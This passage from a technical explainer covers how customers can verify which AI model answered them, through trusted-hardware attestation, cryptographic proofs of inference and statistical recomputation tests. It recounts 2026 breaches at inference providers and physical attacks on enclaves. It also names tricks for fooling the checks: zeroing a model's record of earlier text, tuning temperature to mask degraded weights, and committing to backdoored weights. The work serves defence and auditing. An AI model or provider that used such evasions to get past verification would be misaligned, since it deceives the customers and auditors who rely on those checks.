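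One company can fill several roles, and this can make the evidence worthless. If the provider runs the verifier and the pharmacist sees only a green tick on the provider's website, the tick is only the provider's claim that the check passed. If the provider also supplies the approved measurements and nobody else has examined the software, even a valid attestation shows only that the provider is running the software it said it would run, not what that software does.

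Many users don't check attestations. Phala warns that ordinary web clients don't verify its gateway's attestation. These clients still get normal replies, so a customer can pay for attested inference without anyone ever checking a quote.

### From an attestation to one reply

An attestation describes a machine. To get from there to "67 mL/min", the pharmacist needs an unbroken chain:

| Link | Evidence for it | What the reader knows if only this link is missing |
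|---|---|---|
| The chip is genuine | Certificates leading to the chip maker; current firmware | Very little, since anyone could have written the quote |
| It loaded an approved image | A measurement that matches an approved value | A genuine chip loaded some software |
| Published source builds to that image | Somebody outside rebuilt it and got the same measurement | The machine runs a particular image, but outsiders can't tell what is in it |
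| It loaded the right weights | The attested code checked them against a model commitment | The promised server software ran some model |
| This reply came from inside | A signature with the attested key over the request and the reply | A suitable machine exists, but the reply may have come from another one |

The third link depends on a *reproducible build*, which produces the same bytes every time anyone compiles the same source. Ordinary builds often don't, because compilers insert dates and file paths, and libraries downloaded during the build change over time. With a reproducible build, one careful outsider can rebuild the image and publish the measurement for the pharmacist's software to use. Phala tells its clients to get their list of approved releases independently, because a source link proves nothing when the running software supplies it.

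Some providers haven't yet published all of their serving code. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the Canadian company Cohere plans to open-source its full serving software so that independent auditors can check that it doesn't log or leak customers' data. Until then, customers can compare measurements but have to take Cohere's word for what the measured code does.

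A model's weights can take up hundreds of gigabytes, and the server usually loads them after it starts, so the measurement may cover only the program and its configuration. If that configuration only names a model to download, whoever controls the download can supply a different file under the same name. To prevent this, the attested program can hash the weights as it loads them and stop unless the hash matches a commitment in the measured configuration. Hashing 500 gigabytes at 2 gigabytes per second takes about four minutes, and the server only has to do it at startup.

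With an open model, anyone can download the weights and compute the same hash. With a closed model, the customer can tell whether this month's weights are the same as last month's but can't independently verify that the hash belongs to the model the company advertises.

Phala's gateway passes requests to separate model servers, and a receipt may include an entry recording that the gateway verified the server. Phala points out that this entry is only the gateway's assertion. To confirm it, the client has to fetch the record of the session with that server, recompute its hash, verify the evidence inside it, and check that the receipt's timestamp falls within the session's validity period. How much that evidence covers varies by model provider.

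A complete chain can show whether the provider adds a hidden prompt, which a receipt alone can't. If the published code builds the model's input only from the user's request, and the attested machine runs that code without interference, there is no hidden prompt. If the code inserts a fixed prompt from the measured configuration, outsiders can read that prompt or at least notice when it changes.

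### Code that was loaded and code that behaves

A measurement identifies the code the machine loaded, whether or not that code has bugs. The attestation is still valid if the code writes every prompt to an outside log. A measurement taken at startup also doesn't change if an attacker takes over the program an hour later.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that iPhones send to Apple's servers, is one of the most ambitious systems of this kind. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that a researcher received $150,000 for finding a flaw in the system's code. An attestation of the flawed version would have been accurate, so checking it would not have stopped an iPhone from sending a request.

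The way a machine gets its configuration can be just as vulnerable. Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) describes how an attacker used a flaw in one of its cloud services to make unauthorised changes to some customers' protected machines. The attacker added a script that ran before the customer's program and may have read its decrypted secrets. Measurements can reveal such a change only if they cover the script and the client checks again after the change.

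### The incidents of November 2026

Over several months in 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web address and fake credentials for an Amazon cloud account. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains that anyone who tried to log in with the credentials revealed which prompt they had read. At least three providers showed signs of leaks. In response, OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, removed three of them and withdrew its zero-data-retention label from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution.

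Miller (2026) says in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that Phala was apparently one of the three providers. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) doesn't name them, but it links to a preliminary incident report from Phala. Phala's apparent involvement was awkward for advocates of trusted hardware, because Phala sells only TEE-based inference and offers it as proof that it keeps no data.

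According to Miller, the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, so the TEE's protection wasn't in use. The attacker had also broken into systems outside the TEE, getting in through a monitoring dashboard, according to the Phala incident report that Miller cites. An open source developer had previously reported similar problems with bypass modes at Phala. Miller thinks the TEE should have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly. That seems right, but it doesn't help a customer who relied on the company's description of its service. A client might catch this kind of failure if it requires a valid quote from the server that handles its request and rejects debug and bypass settings.

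NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an attack on attested software running inside an active TEE. An intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, an open source program for serving models, and could run code on one inference server. On November 8 the intruder could have observed its requests, including those in confidential mode. From that server the intruder also reached other systems, downloaded the account details of about 100 users and got into 18 agents that weren't running in a TEE. The company acknowledges that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host, but not from a vulnerability in the software inside.

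In its report, NEAR AI blames SGLang. Miller also points to two mistakes by NEAR AI that the report omits. The company never set the password meant to protect SGLang's administrative functions, and a bug in its proxy let an outside request reach them. Someone who read only NEAR AI's report would therefore underestimate the company's part in the breach.

The report describes requests that an intruder could have read, but it does not describe any altered replies. However, someone who can run code inside the TEE may also be able to change replies or use the key that signs them. A valid quote and signature from the affected server during the break-in would therefore be weak evidence that the promised model wrote a given reply.

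The third case concerns Venice, which resells inference from other companies and offers to encrypt conversations so that Venice itself can't read them. A researcher who writes as KTibow found that the key for encrypting the answer was sent outside the encrypted part of the request. Miller explains that Venice's server handled this key on every request, so an insider or intruder could have substituted another key and read the answers. Miller doesn't report that anyone exploited this design weakness. It could also threaten content integrity, because someone who had decrypted an answer could change it and encrypt it again for the user, unless a signature from inside the TEE covered the text and the user's software checked it.

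Four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller, had examined the same code and missed the problem. Similarly, teemoon, a company that makes an app for NEAR AI's service, had reviewed every NEAR AI image since July. It noted in August that the administrative functions required no password, but missed the two further steps that the attacker used. In both cases anyone could inspect the code, and people did, but that wasn't enough. Miller knows of only one professional audit, from 2025, of the software that these services share, and of no private inference provider with a bug bounty that covers it.

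These cases don't show that TEE providers are less safe than others. Miller estimates that they carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, so one of three removals is a disproportionate share, but three is a tiny sample. Their failures are also easier to see. Outsiders could trace the missing password because NEAR AI publishes its configuration, while a conventional provider could make the same mistake without anyone outside knowing.

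### When the operator can touch the machine

Everything so far assumes that the provider can't access the chip's keys or change protected memory. Since 2025, researchers have broken that assumption several times with small devices attached to a server's memory. *TEE.fail*, disclosed in October 2025, works on the DDR5 memory in current servers. It also requires control of the operating system. Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attack takes three minutes, after which the protections of Intel, AMD and Nvidia can no longer be trusted.

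TEE.fail only intercepted the traffic between processor and memory, but *DDRop*, from September 2026, interferes with it so that the processor reads old data as if it were current. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the device costs less than $200 to build and that the attacker needs control of the server's software and brief physical access. On an up-to-date Intel system, the researchers overwrote the measurement that a virtual machine uses to prove what it loaded. A machine under the attacker's control could then pass as an approved one, which execution evidence is supposed to prevent.

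Intel and AMD responded to the 2025 attacks by saying that their products are not designed to resist this kind of physical tampering. Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The chip makers' position is defensible for a hospital that rents a protected machine from a large cloud company, because that company guards its buildings and its technicians gain nothing by changing the answer to a question about creatinine. The position is much harder to defend when the model provider owns the servers, because the provider has physical access to them and could save money by secretly running a cheaper model.

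A provider might not have to attack every machine. If it extracts the signing key from one chip, it can sign attestation quotes for software that never ran, and send replies from any ordinary server, until the chip maker learns of the theft and revokes the key. The attack takes skill and would be hard to justify if discovered, which deters providers but falls short of attestation's aim of making cheating impossible.

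Phala (2025) said in response to TEE.fail that its cloud customers remained fully protected, but that attestation alone doesn't prove where a workload runs. A verifier could partly fix this weakness by accepting quotes only from chips that an independent data centre has registered as on its premises. The pharmacist would then have to trust the data centre as well as the chip maker, which is reasonable if the data centre has no stake in which model runs.

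The physical attacks matter less when the attacker can't reach the hardware. Someone who breaks in over the internet can't attach a device to the memory, and neither can an employee without physical access to the machines. A properly configured TEE is still a real obstacle to both.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer

Both companies have published white papers on inference in protected machines. In its research, Anthropic treats this as a way to protect model weights from theft as well as customers' data from disclosure, so a company with closed models has its own reasons to want the technology.

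OpenAI has begun to test trusted hardware for private inference. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced a pilot with a small group of business customers on November 25, 2026. Prompts and replies stay encrypted outside isolated, attested hardware, and OpenAI isn't supposed to be able to read them. *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, says the product is in alpha and has no published price. A companion feature automates safety reviews so that OpenAI's staff can complete them without seeing the content.

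Anthropic's nearest product, as 凤凰网 describes it, is a service announced in September 2026 that stores business customers' data in their own cloud accounts, under their own keys, and sends alerts from automated monitoring straight to them. This gives customers more control over stored data, but it isn't attestation and doesn't provide evidence of which model produced a reply.

OpenAI's pilot may not provide that evidence either, since its purpose is privacy. An attested machine can keep the pharmacist's question secret while running any model. To learn which model ran, the pharmacist would need the attested code to enforce a commitment to the model's weights, and a reply signed inside the machine. OpenAI could add both without revealing the weights. The pharmacist would then know that the same model had answered every time, but would still have to trust OpenAI that it was the model the company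 had tested and advertised.

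## Execution evidence from cryptographic proofs

Trusted hardware is weakest when the provider owns the servers, because the evidence then depends on a chip that the provider can tamper with. A proof of inference requires no special chip. The provider runs the model and then computes the proof, a file of numbers that the pharmacist's software can check on an ordinary processor without having the weights or trusting a chip maker.

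### What the proof states

Suppose the provider has published a model commitment $C$, the pharmacist has sent a request $x$, and the reply is $y$. The proof shows that the provider knows weights $W$ and a secret random value $t$ for which

$$\text{Com}(W, t) = C \quad\text{and}\quad F(W, x, s) = y.$$

Here Com is the method for computing commitments, and $F$ is a fixed program that specifies the model's architecture, how to round every number and the rule for choosing each token. The *seed*, $s$, supplies the randomness for that choice. A *greedy* rule, which always takes the highest-scoring token, needs no seed.

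The proof must show that the provider knows weights that match the commitment and produce the reply, because the existence of such weights is not evidence. A commitment is far shorter than the weights, so a vast number of possible weights share it, and for almost any reply, some of them would probably produce it. Because the commitment is binding, a provider that knows such weights must be using the ones it committed to.

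The system therefore needs both completeness, which lets an honest provider's proof pass, and *knowledge soundness*, which is stronger than ordinary soundness. Knowledge soundness means that a provider that doesn't know suitable weights has almost no chance of producing a valid proof, even if such weights exist.

The system should also have *zero knowledge*, meaning that the proof reveals nothing about the weights except that the statement is true. Formally, a system has this property if a program without the weights could make convincing imitations of proofs when allowed to choose the verifier's random questions itself. Real proofs then can't contain information about the weights, because the program could make the imitations without them.

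Zero knowledge applies only to the proof. A competitor can still learn about a model by studying its replies.

### Why checking can be cheaper than computing

A test that the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s shows how someone can check a calculation without repeating it. It works for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in a language model. Suppose the provider says that $AB = C$, where

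$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

The verifier picks a random vector $r$ and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. With $r=(1,2)$, $Br$ is $(17,23)$, and both $A(Br)$ and $Cr$ are $(63,143)$. If the provider changes the 50 to 51, $Cr$ becomes $(63,145)$ and no longer matches $A(Br)$. With $r=(1,0)$, the two would still match, because the zero multiplies the column that contains the changed entry.

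If the verifier picks each entry of $r$ from $n$ possible values, a wrong $C$ passes with probability at most $1/n$. This is because, when a row of $C$ contains an error and every entry of $r$ is fixed except the one that multiplies the error, at most one value of the remaining entry makes the row pass.

Multiplying two matrices of a realistic size, 5,000 rows by 5,000 columns, takes 125 billion multiplications in the usual way, while the test takes 75 million.

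The provider mustn't learn $r$ before it has fixed $C$. If it knew that $r$ would be $(1,2)$, it could replace the bottom row of $C$ with $(45,49)$. Both numbers are wrong, but $Cr$ is still $(63,143)$.

The pharmacist can't use Freivalds' test directly, because it requires the weights, which are secret and very large.

### From one multiplication to a whole model

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a proof system that gets around this with a commitment, the sumcheck protocol, lookups and the Fiat–Shamir transform.

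The provider encodes the weights with an error-correcting code. The encodings of any two different sets of weights differ in at least half of their numbers, so a verifier who inspects random positions will soon detect a substitution. The provider builds a Merkle tree over the encoded numbers, and its root is the commitment to the weights. For each request, the provider also commits to the *trace*, the intermediate numbers of that run.

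*Sumcheck* reduces a claim about a whole matrix product to a claim about a single value of each matrix. Number the rows and columns 0 and 1. The matrices above then follow the formulas

$$A(i,k)=1+2i+k,\quad B(k,j)=5+2k+j,\quad C(i,j)=19+24i+3j+4ij.$$

For example, $C(1,1)$ is 50. The formulas also give values for other numbers, and the rule for multiplying matrices still holds there: $C(i,j)$ is the sum of $A(i,k)B(k,j)$ over $k=0$ and $k=1$. The check goes as follows:

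1. The verifier picks a random point, say $i=2$ and $j=3$, where $C$ is 100.
2. The provider sends the polynomial $g(k)=A(2,k)\,B(k,3)=2k^2+18k+40$.
3. The verifier checks that $g(0)+g(1)=40+60=100$.
4. It picks a random $k$, say 4, and finds $g(4)=144$.
5. The only remaining question is whether $A(2,4)\times B(4,3)$ is 144. It is, since $9\times16=144$.

If the provider had changed 50 to 51, $C(2,3)$ would be 106, and the provider would need a false polynomial to match. Two different polynomials of this kind agree at no more than two values of $k$, so checking at a random $k$ from a huge range would almost certainly expose the false one. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds.

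If $B$ holds the weights, the verifier gets $B(4,3)$ from the commitment, with evidence that the value is right. $A$ holds the layer's input, which is the previous layer's output, so the verifier checks $A(2,4)$ with another sumcheck on that previous layer. The verifier continues layer by layer, from the reply back to the request.

Between the multiplications, a model also rounds numbers and applies functions that aren't simple sums and products. Here the verifier uses a table of every permitted input with its output, and the provider proves that each pair in the trace comes from the table. Sable uses a method called LogUp, which turns each pair into a single number and checks the equation

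$$\sum_i \frac{1}{X-a_i} = \sum_j \frac{m_j}{X-t_j}$$

at a random $X$. The $a_i$ are the entries that the run used, the $t_j$ are the entries in the table, and $m_j$ is the number of times the run used entry $j$. An entry that isn't in the table leaves a term on the left with no match on the right.

The lookup check can fail if the run is too long. Proof systems do arithmetic modulo a prime $p$, so $p$ copies of the same forbidden entry cancel out of the equation. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion, while a run of 16,384 tokens through a model with 32 billion parameters needs about 700 billion lookups. Solberg therefore divides the lookups into batches of fewer than $p$.

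So far the verifier has had to send random questions and wait for answers. With the *Fiat–Shamir transform*, the provider computes each question by hashing the statement and everything it has already sent. If the provider changes an earlier number to suit a question, the question changes too. The finished proof is a file that the hospital's lawyer could check two years later without the provider's help.

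However, a dishonest provider can privately retry until it gets easy questions. If one attempt succeeds with probability $e$, then the probability that at least one of $Q$ attempts succeeds is at most about $Qe$, so designers have to make $e$ extremely small.

### Proofs for large models

According to Solberg, in 2024 a system called zkLLM proved inference for models with up to 13 billion parameters in under fifteen minutes. It already combined sumcheck with lookups, and it kept proofs short by using commitments based on elliptic curves, which some experts suspect the December 2026 findings have weakened.

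Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve on November 2, 2026. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, notes that FlashProve relies on hash functions, which Anthropic says protects it against quantum computers. Anthropic tested it on Meta's openly available Llama 4 Maverick, not on Claude. Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token, because its mixture-of-experts layers send each token to one of 128 *experts*, or blocks of weights, plus one that all tokens share. The proof covers only the experts that ran, and it shows that the model selected them correctly without revealing which they were.

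The table compares FlashProve with Sable and with VerInf, an earlier open-source system that also proved a run of Maverick. The VerInf figures come from 智东西's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), a Chinese report on FlashProve's technical details.

| | VerInf | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Length of the run | 1,000 tokens | 1,024 tokens, the maximum | 4,096 tokens |
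| Proving time | 14.3 hours | 58 seconds alone, or 223 seconds for a batch of 24 | 92.5 seconds |
| Hardware for proving | One DGX Spark, a small desktop machine | One H100 | One RTX PRO 6000 |
| Proof size | 93.6 GB | 18.8 MB | 141 MB |
| Checking time | 17.7 hours on 20 processor cores | 17 seconds on 24 threads, or 21 on one | 19 seconds on one core |

The hardware and tasks differ, so the table is a poor guide to which method is best. But proofs for large models have become practical to check.

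Producing these proofs still takes much more computing time than running the model. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve takes about 72 times as much GPU time as the prompt-reading stage of ordinary inference, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as a different baseline, its own program for running the same model. Solberg puts the cost of a proof for a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents.

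A customer doesn't need a proof for every reply, though. FlashProve proves requests after the provider has answered them, so the customer could ask for proofs of a random 1% of them. That would cut the average overhead to somewhat less than ordinary inference itself requires. If the provider had used a cheaper model for 5% of requests, 100 random checks would have a 99.4% chance of catching it. This works only if the provider can't predict which requests the customer will pick and keeps records of all of them until the customer has picked.

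When the proof is generated after the reply, the user also has to wait for it. In a batch of 24, the pharmacist would wait about four minutes. That may be acceptable before a risky dose, but the proof can't protect anyone who acts on the reply at once.

FlashProve's headline speed of 110 tokens a second counts every token in the request, but in the main test each proof checks only one output token, the one right after the prompt. The proof shows that this token had the highest score. If the pharmacist's reply starts with "67", such a proof might cover that number and nothing after it. An optional mode checks every token of the reply in about the same time, at 39 reply tokens a second, but its rule is looser than requiring each token to have the highest score.

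Solberg adds that FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and that a reply still verifies after someone cuts it short. A reply giving "67 mL/min" without the condition about stable creatinine would therefore pass. Sable's proof includes the rule for when the model stops, so the shortened reply would fail. DeepProve, another 2026 system, also covers every token a model generates for a prompt.

Sable can also check sampling. It takes the seed from a nonce that the client chooses, so the same request and nonce always give the same reply. This stops a gateway from sending the same request twenty times and forwarding the reply its operator prefers, which receipts alone do not prevent. A user can still collect different replies by changing the nonce and keep the most convenient one.

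FlashProve's main advantage over Sable is zero knowledge. Sable's proofs reveal a little about the weights, so a provider of a closed model would leak them after about 20,000 proofs. Solberg therefore intends the current version for open models and for auditors. FlashProve hides the weights but not the architecture. Each batch uses up some of the randomness that hides the weights, so one commitment lasts for at most 688,127 batches, or about 16 million requests in batches of 24. The provider then has to make a new commitment, which takes about 39 minutes.

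FlashProve also proves its protocol's completeness, soundness and zero knowledge in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. The release includes a C++ verifier for everyday use and a slow one in Lean. According to Pogorelec, the Lean verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers, and it agreed with the C++ verifier on every test proof.

These theorems don't cover everything that runs. AI wrote the fast code from the Lean description, and nobody has proved that the two are equivalent. The formal proof of zero knowledge doesn't yet extend to batches, although FlashProve gets its speed from them. If the verifier is sound, a bug in the program that makes the proofs can't get a false statement accepted, but it could still leak the weights or leave an honest provider without a valid proof. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model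 really answered you* that Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress".

### The model that is proved and the model that is served

FlashProve and Sable prove the behaviour of a model that uses whole numbers, but most providers serve models that use *floating-point* numbers, which have a limited number of digits and a movable decimal point. The order in which floating-point numbers are added can change the result. If a computer keeps three significant digits, $(1000+4)+4$ gives 1000, because 1004 rounds down to 1000 after each addition, while $1000+(4+4)$ gives 1010, because 1008 rounds up.

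On a server, the order of arithmetic operations depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. The same weights and request can therefore give slightly different scores. This usually doesn't affect the output, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, it can change which one is chosen, and every later token may then change too. A proof requires a program $F$ with exactly one right result, so designers replace the original model with an integer version.

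The integer and floating-point versions of a model sometimes disagree about things that matter to the user. In one of Anthropic's examples, the floating-point model gives a cooking time of 7 minutes and the integer model gives 8. FlashProve's integer model and the 16-bit model differed on the most likely next token at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another. For Sable, the figure was 13.7% with Qwen2.5-32B.

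Even at the lowest of these rates, honest replies would often fail a strict check. The pharmacist's reply has about 12 tokens. If each had an independent 6.8% chance of differing, at least one would differ 57% of the time, and an honest provider would then be unable to prove the reply. The real failure rate is probably lower, because a model's predictions are more certain for its own replies than for somebody else's text. But a provider could still hardly promise to prove its replies, and a customer couldn't tell whether a mismatch came from rounding or tampering.

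Solberg's solution is to serve the integer model itself, so that the proof covers the same program that produces the output. This reduces accuracy somewhat. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B was 8.3% worse on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But the integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. That loss may be small enough for many uses, but the provider should test the integer version separately.

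If the provider instead keeps the floating-point model, the check can accept tokens that score nearly as well as the integer model's top-scoring token. A looser rule accepts more honest replies but also gives a dishonest provider some choice of tokens. If "67" and "57" have similar scores, both might pass.

### FlashProve-Next and sampled checks

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a way to prove floating-point inference directly. Despite the name, it is an independent researcher's work, not a new version from Anthropic. The provider first commits to the weights it uses, their number formats, any hidden prompts, the sampling rule and the largest rounding error each operation may cause. The server then runs as usual while extra software records intermediate results. After the reply, the provider commits to this record and proves that a random sample of the steps is correct.

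Each check starts from the recorded inputs of the step it verifies, so rounding errors don't build up across layers. In tests on five models, the checks rejected none of 1.85 million blocks of honest matrix computation.

To check a FlashProve proof, the pharmacist needs the model's whole input, so a provider with a secret system prompt would have to reveal that prompt. FlashProve-Next includes the system prompt in the commitment, which lets the provider prove that it used the prompt without showing the text.

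How many steps to sample depends on how much cheating the verifier is willing to miss. If half of the work is bad, each random check has a one-half chance of missing it, and $k$ checks all miss it with probability $2^{-k}$. Song allows for a provider that makes $2^{64}$ attempts and wants it to succeed with probability at most $2^{-40}$. In outline, this requires

$$2^{64}\times 2^{-k}\le 2^{-40},$$

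so $k$ must be at least 104. Song uses 105 checks in each of three pools, or 315 in all. Lower thresholds catch smaller cheats but cost more:

| Threshold for bad work | Checks in all | Proving cost compared with a threshold of one half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 315 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 615 | 1.95 times |
| 0.2 | 981 | 3.1 times |
| 0.1 | 2,073 | 6.6 times |

There is no guarantee below the threshold. At the default of one half, Song accepts that a provider could skip just under half of the computation in a category, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every reply. The default suits the fraud Song has in mind, which is sending requests to a cheaper model, because that makes practically all of the work bad. It suits the pharmacist much less well, because changing "67" to "76" affects only one or two of about 12 tokens, so a valid proof doesn't rule it out. Random checks might well catch the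 change, but the pharmacist can't count on them.

Some shortcuts save a lot of computation and still pass the checks. A model normally refers back to all the earlier text, but a provider can skip the parts that hardly affect the next token. The resulting difference may be no larger than ordinary rounding error. In Song's measurements on a model with 4 billion parameters, when the checks covered only the outputs of this step, skipping could save 12–15% of the computation with 4,000 tokens of text and 34–55% with 16,000 to 32,000. Checking one more recorded number reduced the savings to 6–8% and 19–37%. The pharmacist may not mind, because the reply would be nearly the same, but a customer who pays for the full computation might.

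A more worrying trick is to set the model's internal record of the earlier text to zero after the first few layers. The later steps correctly process zeros, so most checks pass. Song estimates that in an 80-layer model this could save about 70% of the work of reading the text, while only about 4% of the computation would count as incorrect. The effect on the quality of replies is unknown. Song leaves the trick out of scope as "exotic" because nobody would do it except to get past the checks, but that is a weak reason when the customer suspects deliberate fraud. FlashProve-Next is therefore better evidence against ordinary cost-cutting than against cheating by a provider that has studied the verifier.

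It is also at an earlier stage than FlashProve. In a lighter setting with 153 checks, a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time. The zero-knowledge argument for this faster version is still incomplete.

### What a model commitment leaves open

Even a perfect proof links a reply only to a commitment, a string of characters that doesn't itself identify a product. If a provider publishes its cheap model's commitment under the name of its expensive one, every proof will still pass. With an open model, outsiders can detect this by computing the commitment from the weights, but only if the commitment uses no secret randomness, as in Sable. FlashProve's commitment does include secret randomness, so outsiders would need the provider's help to check it.

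As with trusted hardware, customers of a closed model can tell whether the commitment has changed, but not which model it belongs to. A public append-only log would also let them check that other customers have the same commitment.

A commitment doesn't show that a model is safe. A provider can commit to weights with a hidden backdoor and correctly prove that every reply came from them. But proofs can connect a model to tests that others have run. The workshop report *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes proving which version of a model is running as both technically feasible and commercially useful, because an auditor could learn whether it is the version that outside evaluators tested. The evaluators would also need proofs during their own tests, since the provider could otherwise give them one model and commit to another.

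The same method could help the pharmacist. If the answers to a test of dosing questions and the reply the pharmacist received all come with proofs for commitment $C$, the test results are relevant to that reply, as long as the system prompt and settings also match.

A valid proof is little evidence of how much work the provider did or when. Song's proof shows that the provider has a suitable record of the computation, but not which GPU produced it. A provider can also commit to a "hollow" model, which needs far less computation to produce its answers than its declared size suggests.

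In one use Anthropic has suggested, a regulator who wants a company to use its chips for serving models, and not for training stronger ones, could ask for proofs of the inference the company says it performed. As 智东西 points out, such proofs can show that this inference took place, but they can't rule out that the company was also training another model.

Anthropic also suggests proving that a model spent at least a million tokens looking for a flaw in a piece of software and found none. FlashProve can't yet prove such a long search, because it handles only 1,024 tokens at a time. A later version might, but the reader would still have to look at the prompt, because even a long search is poor evidence if the provider told the model to look in the wrong place.

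## Execution evidence from recomputation and statistical tests

A verifier who has the model's weights can check a reply without a proof by running the model again and comparing the results. This takes no more computation than producing the reply did, and far less than a full proof of inference. The main difficulty is interpreting a mismatch.

### Why the same request gives different answers

A verifier can remove the randomness in token choice by always asking for the highest-scoring token or by fixing the seed, but the outputs may still differ. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which the model Qwen-3-235B received the same request 1,000 times, with no random choice of tokens, and produced 80 different outputs.

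The remaining differences come from floating-point rounding, which depends on the order in which numbers are added. Willison quotes the AI company Thinking Machines, which found that this order changes mainly because the server's load changes. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how its *kernels*, the small programs that run on a GPU, split up long sums. In mixture-of-experts models, the other requests in the batch can also affect which experts handle a token.

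Thinking Machines wrote *batch-invariant* kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and used them to run the model Qwen3-8B deterministically. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding such kernels to SGLang, the serving program that NEAR AI used. If the provider and the verifier both use such kernels, the same software and the same type of GPU, the verifier can require an exact match.

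Repeated runs of the same model on the same input often don't produce identical results. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* points out that batch-invariant kernels don't fix differences caused by splitting the model across a different number of GPUs. A verifier with a different setup therefore has to tolerate small discrepancies, and a dishonest provider can try to keep its cheating within that tolerance.

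### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

DiFR measures how far each token in a reply is from the one the verifier would have picked. It relies on a common way to sample, in which the software adds random noise to every token's score and takes the highest total:

$$t = \arg\max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i).$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's score for token $i$, $T$ is the temperature and $g_i$ is the noise. The seed determines the noise, so a verifier with the seed can compute the same totals, apart from rounding.

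Suppose the model is about to write the pharmacist's number, and the verifier's totals are 9.30 for "67", 9.29 for "66" and 6.60 for "57". If the reply contains "66", the gap is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If it contains "57", the gap is 2.70, which is suspicious.

It isn't proof, though. With Llama 3.1 8B, roughly one honest token in 2,000 had a gap that large or was a token the verifier's settings ruled out. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, when the provider and the verifier used different types of GPU, the figure was at least one in 500. At that rate, an honest 12-token reply would contain such a token more than 2% of the time.

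Karvonen and colleagues therefore average the gaps over many tokens. They tested three models on 2,000 prompts, introducing deliberate faults such as storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three. Each figure is the chance that a faulty batch of tokens looks more suspicious than an honest one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Tokens compared | 4-bit weights | 8-bit record of the earlier text | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
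|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71% | 59% | 50% |
| 300 | 99.9% | 92% | 56% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 98% | 62% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 77% |

A verifier could learn a lot about a fault of this kind by checking a few hundred replies like the pharmacist's together, though one reply that short would reveal little. When the verifier had the same hardware and software as the provider, it could detect even the change in temperature from a few thousand tokens.

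A verifier without the seed can check how probable the reply's tokens are, on average, under the model. This check needs roughly 5 to 10 times as many tokens for some faults, and a dishonest provider can defeat it. Karvonen and colleagues took a model with degraded weights and adjusted its temperature until the average matched that of the honest model. The check then performed near chance, but DiFR still detected the fault.

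DiFR requires the provider only to let the customer set the seed and to disclose how it samples. At temperature zero, sampling adds no random noise, so anyone with the weights can check a service today. Karvonen and colleagues checked five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B this way. Groq's replies were close to those of the 16-bit reference model, and Silicon Flow's resembled those of its advertised 8-bit version. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older template for formatting the conversation, which probably explains much of their difference. A dishonest provider could evade this check by running the right model only for requests at temperature zero.

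For closed models, only the provider and anyone it gives the weights to can use DiFR. It could still be useful to the provider. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks in 2025. The bug stopped the software from choosing the most likely tokens, and some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal numbers

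Tokens are a coarse signal, since a degraded model often picks the same ones as the original. A model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to each token, differ even then. Storing all of them would take too much space, so Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, keep only a fingerprint:

1. For every 32 new tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest activations from the model's last hidden layer. Rounding affects large values less than small ones.
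2. It encodes their positions and values as a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes.
3. The verifier runs the same model over the request and the finished reply, finds its own 128 largest activations and compares them with the fingerprint, allowing for small differences.

The verifier can process the whole reply at once instead of generating it token by token. Ong and colleagues say this makes checking up to 100 times faster than the original inference. Karvonen and colleagues give a speedup of 3 to 5 times for processing text this way.

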